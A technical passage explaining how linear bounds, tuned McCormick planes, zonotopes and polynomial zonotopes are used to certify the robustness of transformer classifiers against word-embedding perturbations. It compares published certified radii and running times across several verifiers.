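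Two later groups ran the method as a baseline on models they trained themselves. Huang and colleagues used the same architecture and tested 60 word positions on Yelp. The average certified ℓ2 radius was 0.307 with one layer, 0.211 with two and 0.130 with three. It fell by a factor of 2.4, compared with 6.7 in the original experiment. The two experiments used different models and sentences, and Huang and colleagues describe propagating the bounds backwards all the way to the input, so the rate of decline depends on more than the planes.

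The baseline took up to 21 seconds to check one radius for a three-layer model. A binary search needed about 15 such checks on average, so finding the certified radius for one word could take around five minutes.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested deeper models. For vectors of 256 coordinates, the combined method gave these average ℓ2 radii, with the time needed to find the radius for one word:

| Layers | SST radius | SST time | Yelp radius | Yelp time |
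|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.272 | 5.5 s | 0.125 | 5.4 s |
| 6 | 0.070 | 16.3 s | 0.0054 | 23.7 s |
| 12 | 0.0042 | 53.3 s | not reported | not reported |

The computation was still feasible at 12 layers, where it took about ten times as long as at three. But the certified radius on SST fell by a factor of 65 over that range, and on Yelp it fell by a factor of 23 between three and six layers. Changing the width of the vectors had much less effect. Across four widths from 128 to 512, the radius for six-layer Yelp models stayed between 0.004 and 0.0074.

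### What the widening gap means

In the original Yelp experiment, the certified radius fell from about half of the upper bound with one layer to about 7% with three. This may be because the proofs become looser as errors build up over more layers, or because the deeper models are easier to fool.

The upper bound does not show which of these explanations is right because it is based only on real words, and the nearest label-changing word can stay at a distance of about 1 while the true radius shrinks. For the three-layer model, the average true radius could be anywhere between 0.072 and about 1, and if it were 0.08, the verifier would be nearly exact.

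The experiment does show that the collapse of the interval bounds comes from the method, regardless of any change in the model's true robustness. The linear bounds prove that the average true radius of the three-layer model is at least 0.072, so the interval result of 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ is too small by a factor of at least 100 million.

A tighter verifier can also expose looseness in the linear bounds if it runs on the same model. Zhang, Shen and colleagues did this with a method that bounds softmax in one step. On the six-layer Yelp model with 256 coordinates, it raised the average ℓ2 radius from 0.0054 to 0.012, so the original bounds missed at least half of the true radius. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) used zonotopes and reported average radii 28 times larger than the state of the art at the time. Part of the decline with depth could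 still be real. Measuring that part would require exact verification or attacks that search the whole embedding space, not only the points that correspond to words.

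## Choosing the plane to suit the property

The 2020 verifier uses the same pair of planes for every product and every property. The one-word example with q = k = x shows what this can cost. Its two lower McCormick planes, −q − k − 1 and q + k − 1, reduce to

−2x − 1 and 2x − 1.

Each of these planes falls to −3 at one end of the interval [−1, 1], so either one on its own gives a looser bound than interval arithmetic, which gives −1. The plane halfway between them is the constant −1, which matches the interval arithmetic bound.

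No other plane does better, because every valid lower plane is at most −1 at the centre of the rectangle, and x = 0 is an allowed input.

The halfway plane is the best choice for x², but not for every property. A residual connection can carry x past the attention step and add it back, so that the margin contains x² + x or x² + 2x instead. The planes then give these lower bounds:

| Quantity | Plane −q − k − 1 | Halfway plane | Plane q + k − 1 | Best mixture | True minimum |
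|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | −3 | −1 | −3 | −1 | 0 |
| x² + x | −2 | −2 | −4 | −1 | −0.25 |
| x² + 2x | −1 | −3 | −5 | −1 | −1 |

For x² + 2x, the plane that the 2020 verifier uses is exact. For x² + x, the best choice is a mixture of three parts of that plane to one part of the other. The mean gap can't be used to choose between these planes, because it is the same for every mixture. It is 1 over the whole rectangle and 4/3 over only the pairs that can occur, those with q = k.

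### The gap at the worst input

The lower bound at any input is the true margin minus the gap. A proof therefore succeeds when the gap is smaller than the margin at every input in the perturbation set, so the gap can be large where the margin is larger.

Huang and colleagues treat the gap at the input with the smallest margin as the one that matters. A small enough gap there is necessary for a proof but not sufficient. In the first row of the table, x² is smallest at x = 0, where all the planes have a gap of 1. The two corner planes still give a lower bound of −3 because their gap grows to 4 at one end of the interval. Whether the proof succeeds depends on the lowest value of the bound, which can occur at a different input from the smallest margin.

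A verifier cannot know in advance which input has the smallest margin, because finding it is the original problem. Nor can it know at which input the bound is lowest, because that depends on the planes in every layer. Huang and colleagues therefore leave the planes adjustable and tune them during the proof.

### Tuning a bound by gradient descent

The idea came from networks without attention, where the slope of each ReLU's lower line can be anything from 0 to 1. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats these slopes as variables. Its verifier propagates the bounds back to the input, computes the final bound and finds how that bound changes with each slope, using the same automatic differentiation that trains networks. It then moves every slope a little in the direction that improves the bound, brings any slope that has left the allowed range back into it, and repeats. Every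 intermediate setting gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop as soon as the bound is positive.

If the ranges of the intermediate quantities stay fixed, the best possible slopes give the same bound as a linear program that keeps all the constraints on each ReLU. The linear program takes those ranges as given. Tuning the slopes can give a tighter bound because slopes in early layers affect the ranges in later layers, and narrower ranges allow tighter lines. Xu and colleagues report that tuning is also one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving the linear program.

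*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applied tuning to the products in LSTMs, an older kind of sequence network whose gates multiply one varying quantity by another. In a small worked example, the goal was to prove that one output always exceeds another. The planes with the smallest gap gave a lower bound of −0.11 on the difference, so the proof failed. The paper's method computes several valid planes for each product and uses gradient descent to combine them. The combined planes proved the property.

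### Interpolated planes and tangent planes

Huang and colleagues give two ways to make the planes for attention products adjustable. The first interpolates between the two McCormick planes on each side of the surface. In the notation used for the gaps, σ and τ give the position in the rectangle on a scale from −1 to 1, ε_x and ε_y are the half-widths, and P is the tangent plane at the centre. With one parameter θ for the lower plane and another, θ′, for the upper plane, both between −1 and 1, the bounds are

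xy ≥ P + ε_xε_y[θ(σ + τ) − 1]

xy ≤ P + ε_xε_y[1 − θ′(σ − τ)].

Setting both parameters to −1 gives the planes of the 2020 verifier, and setting them to 1 gives the other McCormick pair. Setting them to 0 gives planes halfway between the two pairs.

The second method starts from the convex quadratic lower bound with the smallest mean gap. Any plane tangent to this quadratic is also a valid lower bound on xy. The point of contact (σ₀, τ₀) is adjustable, but only the sum s = σ₀ + τ₀ affects the plane:

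xy ≥ P + ε_xε_y[s(σ + τ) − s²/2 − 1].

Upper bounds come from tangents to a matching concave quadratic.

For a given rectangle, the tangents are never a better choice than the interpolated planes. A tangent with s between −1 and 1 has the same tilt as the interpolated plane with θ = s but is lower by ε_xε_y s²/2. When s is outside that range, the tangent lies on or below one of the McCormick planes. The two families share only the halfway plane, so the tangent family does not contain the planes of the 2020 verifier.

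Restricting interpolation to mixtures of the two McCormick lower planes doesn't weaken the bound. Any valid lower plane lies on or below the higher of the two at each point, so by the minimax theorem it lies on or below a single mixture of them over the whole rectangle. A verifier that uses one lower plane per product, and constrains the two factors only by the rectangle, therefore never needs a plane from outside this family.

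To keep θ within its limits, Huang and colleagues write it as

θ = 2/(1 + e^(−λ)) − 1

and tune λ, which can be any number. For interpolation they start at λ = −4, which makes θ about −0.964, close to the 2020 planes. They start the tangents at the centre of the rectangle. The verifier then propagates the bounds backwards to the input and adjusts all the parameters to raise the lower bound on the margin.

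In the running example, the bound on x² is −1 − 2|θ|. It starts at about −2.93 and rises towards −1 as θ approaches 0. Progress is slow at first because θ changes very little with λ near the ends of its range. Plain gradient descent would need roughly 80 steps with the step size of 0.2 that Huang and colleagues use.

### BuFFeT: the same planes from a ReLU

Liu and colleagues reach adjustable planes by another route in their verifier, BuFFeT. They begin with the two-plane envelope, which linear bound propagation cannot carry forward. Let A be the lower plane from the 2020 verifier and B the other lower McCormick plane. The higher of the two at each point is

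max(A, B) = A + ReLU(B − A).

For the lower bounds, the higher of two planes A and B is A + ReLU(B − A). The ReLU adds the difference if B is higher and adds nothing otherwise. Similarly, for the upper bounds, the lower of two planes A and B is A − ReLU(A − B).

Replacing the ReLU with its lower line of slope a gives a lower plane:

A + a(B − A) = (1 − a)A + aB.

This is an interpolation between the two McCormick planes. Writing A and B in the earlier notation turns it into

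P + ε_xε_y[(2a − 1)(σ + τ) − 1],

which is the interpolated plane of Huang and colleagues with θ = 2a − 1. The same substitution works for the upper planes. The two methods therefore search exactly the same family, and any difference in their results must come from the tuning, the models or the tests.

Liu and colleagues propose two ways to choose *a*. The optimising version, o-BuFFeT, tunes a separate slope for each bound with Adam, a gradient-based optimiser. It minimises log(1 + e^(−M)), where M is the lower bound on the margin. This expression falls as M rises, so minimising it maximises M.

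The other version, r-BuFFeT, sets a to 0 or 1 by the rule from ordinary ReLU verification, which compares how far the ReLU's input can go below and above zero. For the lower bounds, the input is B − A = 2ε_xε_y(σ + τ), which ranges from −4ε_xε_y to 4ε_xε_y. The input for the upper bounds has the same range. The two distances are therefore always equal under the published formulas, so the rule does not determine whether a should be 0 or 1.

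Liu and colleagues nevertheless report that r-BuFFeT certified radii up to 1.8 times those of the 2020 verifier. Tie-breaking, rounding or a different way of computing the ranges in the program could explain the larger radii. If every tie goes to a = 1, the comparison shows the effect of replacing one McCormick pair with the other.

### How much tuning gains

Huang and colleagues ran the tuned planes on the same models and word positions as the 2020 planes, with 60 positions on Yelp and 50 on SST, taken from 20 correctly classified test examples per dataset. The average ℓ2 radii were:

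| Dataset | Layers | 2020 planes | Tangents | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 |
| SST | 1 | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 |
| SST | 2 | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 |
| SST | 3 | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 |

Interpolation had the largest average in all six settings and in the twelve that used the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms. As expected from the algebra, it always beat the tangents, which sometimes did worse than the fixed planes. Its improvement over the fixed planes was modest, at 9% on the three-layer Yelp model and between 0.3% and 10% across all 18 settings.

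Checking one radius on a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds instead of 21, so finding the certified radius for one word could take 25 minutes instead of five.

According to the paper's introduction, the approach can verify 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot. According to the results section, it performs better than the baseline in more than 85% of cases. These claims differ because a method that raises a radius from 0.130 to 0.131 performs better but proves something new only for perturbation sizes between those two numbers.

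The experiment supports the second claim. It searched for the largest certified radius at each position, so there was no fixed set of instances on which the baseline had failed. The published win counts also fit the second claim. One of the two tuned methods had the largest radius in 849 of 990 comparisons (86%), although one entry lists 54 wins among 50 positions. The abstract of Huang and colleagues gives no percentage and refers only to "many instances".

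The tests of BuFFeT were larger and included deeper models. Liu and colleagues ran 1,400 tasks, 140 on each of ten models. For each dataset, they used transformers with one, two, three and six layers and a four-layer TinyBERT, a compact version of the language model BERT. They perturbed one word in each task and measured distance in the ℓ1 norm.

o-BuFFeT and the 2020 verifier certified similar radii on one-layer models, but o-BuFFeT's radii were up to 3.6 times as large on six-layer models and up to about 2.7 times as large on TinyBERT. These figures are from the most favourable tasks, so they are not comparable with the average gains that Huang and colleagues report. They suggest that tuning matters more in deeper models, where looser bounds in early layers widen the rectangles in later ones.

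Tuning the planes added little in a smaller comparison on the three-layer SST model, which measured the lower bound on the margin at a fixed radius instead of searching for the largest radius. After 100 optimisation steps, o-BuFFeT had improved this bound by an average of 0.46%. A tighter bound on softmax improved it by 1.18%, and the two together improved it by 1.61%. A small change in the margin can still decide a proof when the margin is close to zero, but on this model the planes for the products were not the largest source of avoidable error.

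Finding one radius with o-BuFFeT took 34 to 97 times as long as with the fixed planes, because each optimisation step takes about as long as one run of the 2020 verifier. On the six-layer SST model, the average time rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes.

### Tunable planes before 2026

Both groups used the 2020 verifier as their baseline, although an existing tool could already tune the planes. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes an extension of α,β-CROWN that interpolates between the same two McCormick planes on each side. Each product has one adjustable weight between 0 and 1 for the lower bound and another for the upper bound. The formulas match BuFFeT's, except that the weight applies to the other plane.

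The release notes for Verified Intelligence's *auto_LiRPA*, the library at the core of α,β-CROWN, list support for this work under September 2023. They list sine, cosine and GeLU as newly tunable functions and do not mention multiplication, but the 2024 paper fully describes the tunable planes for multiplication. Huang and colleagues do not cite the paper. Liu and colleagues cite it for branch and bound but do not compare BuFFeT with it.

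The 2026 experiments therefore show that tuned planes beat fixed ones, but not that either new method beats the best existing tool. α,β-CROWN searches the same family of planes for the products, and it also tunes the lines for ReLUs and other functions, which the two newer methods leave fixed. The 2026 papers add the connection to the mean gap and to ReLU bounds, and detailed tests of plane tuning on sentiment models.

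Results from the 2024 paper suggest that tuning alone proves few of the cases that fixed bounds cannot. Shi, Jin and colleagues tested four small vision transformers, which classify images, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 1/255. They kept only instances where fixed bounds had failed and an attack had found no counterexample. Without splitting the problem into smaller regions, α,β-CROWN proved 1 of 67, 3 of 92, 11 of 72 and 7 of 69 instances on the four models, or 22 of 300 in total.

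Memory also limits how much a verifier can tune. One layer of the base transformer has about half a million query-key products, so using two parameters for each takes more than a million parameters. The number grows if every intermediate quantity has its own set of parameters. According to auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, users can make all the quantities in a layer share one set, which saves memory but loosens the bounds slightly. By default, the library also tunes only the bound on the final output and keeps the intermediate ranges fixed, which gives up the effect that let Xu and colleagues do better than a linear program.

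### Why tuning can end below the baseline

The interpolated family contains the 2020 planes, so its best setting is never worse than the baseline, but gradient descent may not find that setting.

For a single product with a fixed rectangle, tuning θ is easy. The bound at each input is linear in θ, and the final bound is the minimum of these linear functions over all inputs. It is therefore concave, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not the global one. In the running example, the bound −1 − 2|θ| is concave and has its only maximum at θ = 0.

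With several layers, back-substitution multiplies θ-dependent coefficients from different layers, so the final bound can contain terms such as θ₁θ₂, which have the same saddle shape as the product xy. The settings in earlier layers also change the rectangles on which later planes depend. The search can stall or climb to a peak that is not the highest. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) likewise show in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification* that finding the tightest linear bounds for a whole network is a non-convex problem.

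In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the fixed planes alone gave the largest radius in 54 of the 990 comparisons. Of these cases, 43 came from the one-layer SST model, so depth does not explain most of them. The starting point of the search may have contributed, because the formula for θ approaches −1 but never reaches it, which places the start slightly away from the 2020 planes. For x² + 2x, where those planes are exact, the starting bound is −1.07 instead of −1.

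In its main tests, o-BuFFeT certified a smaller radius than the baseline on one of the 1,400 tasks. Liu and colleagues plotted the search on three Yelp problems. In one, which began from random slopes, the bound became positive after about 100 steps but took about 600 to overtake the bound from the fixed planes. In another, the fixed planes could not prove the property, but o-BuFFeT proved it after about 800 steps. Stopping the search early, while it is still improving, can therefore leave a looser bound than the baseline's.

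Starting from the fixed planes and keeping the best result found reduces this risk. auto_LiRPA does both by default, while Liu and colleagues list starting from the baseline as future work. Another solution is to run the fixed verifier too and report the larger radius, which is valid because both methods are sound. For o-BuFFeT, this would add at most about 3% to the average running time on any of the ten models.

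## Zonotopes: keeping track of shared dependence

Tuning cannot raise the lower bound on x² above −1, because the planes depend only on the separate ranges of q and k. A zonotope can do better because it records that q and k are the same number. It is built from noise symbols e₁, e₂, …, each of which can take any value between −1 and 1. The verifier writes every quantity in the network as

z = c + g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + … + gₙeₙ,

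where c is the centre and each coefficient gives the size and direction of one symbol's effect. If e₁ appears in two quantities, it has the same value in both. As *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) puts it geometrically, one starts at the centre and moves along each of a list of directions by any amount between −1 and 1. The range of z is c plus or minus the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

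Albarghouthi traces zonotopes to Girard's 2005 work on hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching. Gehr and colleagues first used them on neural networks in 2018.

### The toy network again

In the toy network from the first section, x₁ = 2 + e₁ and x₂ = 1 + e₂. The affine layer gives

y = x₁ − 2x₂ = e₁ − 2e₂.

Affine layers cause no error, because the verifier applies the weights directly to the centres and coefficients. The range of y is [−3, 3], the same as in interval arithmetic, but the symbols preserve its relation to x₁. For example, x₁ − y = 2 + 2e₂, which lies between 0 and 4, while interval arithmetic gives −2 to 6.

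A ReLU needs a new symbol. Over [−3, 3] it lies between the parallel lines y/2 and y/2 + 1.5, so

h = y/2 + 0.75 + 0.75e₃,

where e₃ gives the position between the lines. The margin x₁ − h + 1.5 becomes 2.75 + 0.5e₁ + e₂ − 0.75e₃. Its lower bound is 0.5, the same as with linear bound propagation.

The new symbol, e₃, also fixes the weakness of the forward pass. When a later layer subtracted h from h + x₂, forward linear bounds gave a lower bound of −1 instead of 0. In a zonotope, both copies of h contain the same e₃, so h cancels and leaves x₂ = 1 + e₂, which is never below 0. This is the same bound the backward pass gives, but it needs only a forward pass. However, a zonotope's upper and lower bounds must be parallel, so a verifier cannot choose their slopes separately.

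### Multiplying two zonotopes

The query coordinate between −1 and 2 is q = 0.5 + 1.5e₁, and the key coordinate between 1 and 3 is k = 2 + e₂. Their product is

qk = 1 + 3e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 1.5e₁e₂.

The expanded product has a constant, a linear part and a quadratic remainder. *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation* (Winninger, Urban and Wei, 2025) expands a whole dot product in the same way. An ordinary zonotope cannot represent the quadratic term 1.5e₁e₂, but e₁e₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the verifier can replace the term with 1.5e₃, where e₃ is a new variable with the same range. The resulting range of −4 to 6 is slightly looser than the true range of −3 to 6, which intervals find, but the zonotope also keeps track of how the product changes with q and k.

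Setting e₃ to −1 and 1 gives two planes, each halfway between the two planes of a McCormick pair. *RNN-Guard* (2023) also encloses products between two planes, for networks that process a sequence one step at a time.

In general, q and k share many symbols. If q = q₀ + Σᵢ aᵢeᵢ and k = k₀ + Σⱼ bⱼeⱼ, the remainder is

R = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ eᵢeⱼ.

The fast way to bound R is to multiply the sum of all |aᵢ| by the sum of all |bⱼ|, but this ignores that the same symbols appear in both factors. The precise way goes through the symbols pair by pair. Because eᵢeⱼ = eⱼeᵢ, it adds the coefficients of the two products before taking the absolute value. It also uses the fact that eᵢ² lies between 0 and 1.

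In the running example, q = k = x = e, so the product is e², which is all remainder. The fast bound gives [−1, 1], no better than intervals. The precise bound replaces e² with ½ + ½e′, where e′ is a new symbol, and gives the exact range [0, 1]. With 64 such coordinates, the fast bound on the scaled score is −8 to 8, and the precise bound is the true range, 0 to 8.

The advantage shrinks if a residual connection adds x back, because nothing ties e′ to e:

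| Quantity | Best mixture of McCormick planes | Zonotope, fast | Zonotope, precise | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| x² + x | −1 | −2 | −1 | −0.25 |
| x² + 2x | −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

A tuned plane can bound x² + 2x more tightly than even the precise zonotope, which encloses x² between two horizontal lines before the verifier reaches the residual connection. Tuning can adjust the plane's slope to fit the whole sum, making the bound exact.

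### DeepT

DeepT, the verifier of Bonaert and colleagues, applies zonotopes to a whole transformer. Its first addition is a way to represent perturbation sets that are not boxes. Independent noise symbols describe a box, which suits the ℓ∞ norm but not the ℓ2 or ℓ1 norm. The smallest box around an ℓ2 ball in 256 dimensions has corners 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. DeepT's multi-norm zonotopes therefore limit the joint norm of one group of symbols and use ordinary symbols for the errors that arise later. To find a variable's range, DeepT adds the dual norm of the joint group's coefficients to the sum of the absolute values of the other coefficients.

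DeepT has a fast dot product and a precise one. With E ordinary symbols and d coordinates, the fast one needs on the order of dE operations per score and the precise one dE². According to the instructions for the published code, eth-sri's *DeepT*, experiments that use only the fast version and the linear-bound baseline need a graphics card with 11 GB of memory, and reproducing everything needs one with 24 GB.

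The number of symbols grows quickly because every nonlinear step can add one. For a 32-word sentence in the architecture Shi and colleagues tested, one layer adds up to about 37,000 symbols if each score, exponential, reciprocal, weight, output coordinate and ReLU adds one. The precise dot product would then involve more than a billion pairs of symbols for each score in the next layer.

A verifier must therefore discard symbols. It keeps those with the largest coefficients and, in each quantity, merges the rest into one new symbol that no other quantity shares. Suppose x and y both equal e₁ + 0.1e₂, so that x − y = 0. Discarding e₂ turns x into e₁ + 0.1e₃ and y into e₁ + 0.1e₄, so the verifier now bounds x − y between −0.2 and 0.2. This bound is sound and still much tighter than the interval result of −2.2 to 2.2, but later steps cannot recover the small dependence that was lost.

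DeepT also uses the fact that the attention weights for a query sum to one, which the 2020 verifier ignores. In a zonotope, this fact is a linear equation between noise symbols. Suppose two weights are

a₁ = 0.73 + 0.1e₁ and a₂ = 0.27 + 0.1e₂.

The sum a₁ + a₂ is one only if e₂ = −e₁. If the values are fixed at 5 and 2, the output 5a₁ + 2a₂ can move by 0.7 in either direction when e₁ and e₂ are independent, but only by 0.3 when e₂ = −e₁.

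How much the equation helps depends on the values. In the two-word example, where the values are 2 and −1, the bounds allow the output to move by 0.3 with or without the equation. Adding the same constant to every value does not change how far the true output can move, because the weights sum to one. Zhang and colleagues point out in their 2026 work on interpretability that this is also true of bounds that use the equation, but not of bounds that ignore it.

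### How much tighter DeepT is

Bonaert and colleagues report a 28-fold gain in average radius. This seems to conflict with Huang and colleagues, who write that DeepT is more efficient than the 2020 verifier but does not beat its verification results.

The two statements probably refer to different versions of the 2020 verifier. The published DeepT code uses CROWN-BaF, which has a forward pass through attention, as the baseline, while Huang and colleagues refer to the slower backward propagation. A zonotope moves forwards but preserves many of the cancellations of a backward pass, so it can be far tighter than the first version while improving on the second only in speed. However, Huang and colleagues make the remark in their review of earlier work and measured radii only for planes, so their experiments do not test it.

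The possible improvement also depends on the model's depth. No sound verifier could have raised the average radius by a factor of more than about 14 on the three-layer Yelp model of Shi and colleagues, or about 2 on their one-layer model, because the radius cannot exceed the distance to the nearest word that changes the label. An improvement of 28 times is possible only where the baseline is much looser, as it probably is in deeper models, so it should not be taken as typical of every depth.

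DeepT's second test allowed every word in a sentence to change to any of its synonyms at once. Bonaert and colleagues describe this as the first certification of transformers against synonym attacks on long sequences. A box around each word's synonyms is a zonotope with one symbol per coordinate, so a single pass covers every combination. But all queries and keys then vary from the first layer. Bonaert and colleagues report a high success rate on sentences where checking every combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long.

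### Polynomial zonotopes

The precise dot product still replaces e² with a new symbol unrelated to e. A polynomial zonotope avoids this by allowing products and powers of symbols as terms, so x² is e². *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) notes that polynomial zonotopes are exact for both addition and multiplication, while ordinary zonotopes are exact only for addition. If the queries and keys are linear in the noise symbols, every attention score is exactly a quadratic polynomial in those symbols.

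Even with an exact description, the bound can be loose, because the verifier still has to find the polynomial's minimum. For quadratics, Zhang and colleagues bound each term separately and take every square to lie between 0 and 1. For e² + 2e, this gives a lower bound of −2, no better than the precise zonotope's.

Delaying this step gives tighter bounds because terms can cancel first. Suppose two scores are e² + 1 and e². Their difference is exactly 1, and polynomial zonotopes give this result. Ordinary zonotopes give each square its own new symbol, so the computed difference ranges from 0 to 2.

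Zhang and colleagues use this to prove which position receives the most attention. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so they only need to show that one position's score exceeds each of the others throughout the perturbation set. For each comparison, they subtract the two scores' polynomials and bound only the difference. In the first layer, the bounds came within 0.5% of the most extreme differences an attack could find. On a small model with 16 coordinates, the method certified as many cases as the attack failed to break at all six radii, leaving almost no room for improvement. Linear bounds certified 28 percentage points fewer cases on average.

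The same approach works in the first layer of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, although the scores are no longer exact because of a normalisation step before attention. At a radius of 0.001, the method certified 70.2% of cases. The attack changed the most-attended position in 27.3% of them, so at most 72.7% could have been certified.

### What must be cut

Multiplying a polynomial with h₁ terms by one with h₂ terms can produce h₁h₂ terms. If one word's 256 coordinates vary, its attention score with itself has up to 32,896 quadratic terms. Even the square of that score, a very crude substitute for the exponential in softmax, can have about 183 million terms of degree four. Multiplying by a value within the same layer raises the degree again.

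Zhang and colleagues sort the new terms by size, keep the k largest and enclose the rest in independent noise. The method reduces to interval bounds when k is zero and makes the product exact when every term is kept. They report that 16 terms are enough for nearly exact results when the verifier also uses facts such as the weights summing to one.

A verifier can also simplify the exponents, as Ladner and Althoff do in *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes*, adding an error term to keep the enclosure sound. For instance, when e is between −1 and 1, e³ differs from 0.75e by at most 0.25, so a verifier can replace e³ with 0.75e plus a new noise term that covers the difference.

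*Quadratic Zonotopes* (2014) adds quadratic terms to ordinary zonotopes. In its tests on small numerical programs, the extra terms did not always help. On several versions of one program, ordinary and quadratic zonotopes both gave a range of 0.22 to 0.25, while intervals gave no finite bound.

Cutting terms does not solve the problem of depth. Zhang and colleagues passed polynomial zonotopes through a small four-layer transformer one layer at a time, and the share of attention patterns they could certify fell to zero in the last two layers. On GPT-2, the share was already zero in the second layer.

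To reach deeper layers, they replace all the preceding layers with a single linear approximation around the clean input. They keep its largest directions (128 of 6,144 for GPT-2) and add a remainder for the error. This raised the certified share in GPT-2's second layer from zero to 47.9%. However, they estimate the remainder by sampling inputs and multiply it by a safety factor of up to 2. They call the results sound, but sampling cannot rule out a larger error at an untested input, so these results are not proofs in the sense used for the other verifiers. They also searched for counterexamples in 450 combinations of input and radius and found none, which supports the results but does not prove them.

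They have a formula for a remainder that is certain to be large enough, but on the four-layer model it gave a remainder at least 75 times the sampled estimate. Their fully proved results therefore concern the first layer, where the remainder isn't necessary.

Adding symbols that can only be −1 or 1 to a zonotope produces a hybrid zonotope, which can represent ReLUs exactly, but finding the range of a quantity can then take exponential time. Winninger and colleagues give a faster approximation and conclude that its bounds may be too loose for large language models.

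### Chebyshev polynomials and attention

Exponentials and reciprocals are not polynomials, so a polynomial zonotope must approximate them and add an error term. The usual choice is a Taylor polynomial, which is most accurate near the centre of the range. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, use Chebyshev polynomials instead, which spread the error across the whole range. The precise treatment of squares in the running example is a small case of the same idea. The second Chebyshev polynomial, 2e² − 1, stays between −1 and 1, and calling it e′ gives e² = ½ + ½e′.

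Both versions return the same set for the attention products, because polynomial zonotopes already multiply exactly. Xie and Alanwar show that, for an exponential on its own, Chebyshev polynomials at most about double the width of the range a verifier can handle.

The effect on softmax can be much larger. With two positions, an attention weight is the sigmoid of the difference between the scores:

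a₁ = 1/(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)).

Taylor polynomials centred at zero converge to the sigmoid only when the difference is between −π and π. For differences between −4 and 4, the degree-10 Taylor polynomial has a maximum error of 3.46, even though the sigmoid stays between 0 and 1. The Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree has a maximum error of 0.00044. Score ranges this wide are common once bounds have loosened over a few layers.

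Xie and Alanwar also construct a polynomial enclosure of softmax, which they describe as the first for verification. In one test of softmax decisions, it reached certified radii with degree 1 that the Taylor version reached only with degree 8. The tests they list involve control systems and small classifiers, including one for handwritten digits, so they do not measure how much the method would help inside a transformer.

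## Softmax and the product of weights and values

Softmax must turn the attention scores into weights before the second attention product can begin, and it magnifies any error in them. The ratio of two attention weights depends on the difference between their scores:

a₁/a₂ = exp(s₁ − s₂).

If the bounds on two words' scores are both too wide by δ in each direction, the range for the ratio of their weights is too wide by a factor of e^(2δ) in each direction. For example, two words with true scores of zero each have a weight of 0.5. An error of 0.1 in the score bounds gives each weight a range of 0.45 to 0.55. An error of 1 gives a range of 0.12 to 0.88, and an error of 4 gives 0.0003 to 0.9997, which is almost the whole range a weight can take.

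The weights then multiply the values. If each of the two scores can lie anywhere in [−1, 1] and both values are exactly 5, the output is always 5, because the weights sum to one. A verifier that bounds each weight separately computes a range of [0.12, 0.88] for both, multiplies by 5 and adds the results, which gives an output range of about [1.2, 8.8]. Reaching the ends of that range would require both weights to be 0.12 or both to be 0.88, which cannot happen. For 32 words with the same score intervals and values, the range grows to about [0.7, 30.8].

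DeepT recovers part of this loss with its equation between noise symbols. In their 2026 work on interpretability, Zhang and colleagues keep an interval for each weight and solve a small linear program. To find the lowest output, the program starts with every weight at its lower end. It then adds the remaining weight to the word with the smallest value until that word's weight reaches its upper end, then to the word with the next smallest value, and so on. In the two-word example, this gives exactly 5. On a small two-layer model with ε = 0.05, adding the program to polynomial zonotopes reduced the average width of the output bounds from 197 to 32.

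Even with this repair, weight intervals discard information. Take three words with scores in [−1, 1] and values 0, 1 and 2. Each weight then lies between 0.063 and 0.787. The linear program finds a minimum output of 0.28, using weights of 0.787, 0.150 and 0.063. No scores in the box produce those weights, because the first weight reaches 0.787 only when the other two scores are both −1, which makes the third weight 0.107. The true minimum over the box is 0.32.

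### Bounding softmax in pieces

The 2020 verifier built its linear bounds on each weight from separate bounds on the exponential, the reciprocal and their product. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, start from an improved version of that method, which uses the form

aᵢ = 1/(1 + Σₖ exp(sₖ − sᵢ)),

where the sum runs over all the other positions. DeepT also uses this form, because it avoids multiplying an exponential by a reciprocal.

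In the two-word example, the difference s₂ − s₁ lies between −2 and 2. When the two scores are equal, the usual tangents and chords for the exponential and the reciprocal put the first weight between 0.206 and 0.912. This upper bound is looser than 0.881, the largest weight the scores allow, which a verifier can compute without any linear function. Wei and colleagues found the same weakness in random tests, where the average gap of the linear upper bound was at least ten times that of a constant bound for weights that tend to be small.

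Much of this error comes from replacing a curve with a line and then bounding a second curve over the range of that line. Wei and colleagues instead use the curves themselves as bounds where they can. The sum of exponentials and the reciprocal are both convex, so each can serve as its own lower bound, and only the upper bounds need chords. This gives a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound on the weight, both at least as tight as the linear ones.

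They obtain tighter bounds by taking logarithms. The logarithm of an attention weight is

log aᵢ = −log Σₖ exp(sₖ − sᵢ),

where the sum now includes position i itself. The function log Σ exp, known as log-sum-exp, is convex, so its negative is concave and needs no approximation from above. One chord across the final exponential then turns the upper bound on log aᵢ into an upper bound on aᵢ. For the lower bound, the chords go inside the logarithm and the final exponential stays as it is. Wei and colleagues prove that the log-sum-exp upper bound is never looser than the one from exponentials and reciprocals. For the lower bound they prove this only for two positions, and with more positions the order is sometimes reversed.

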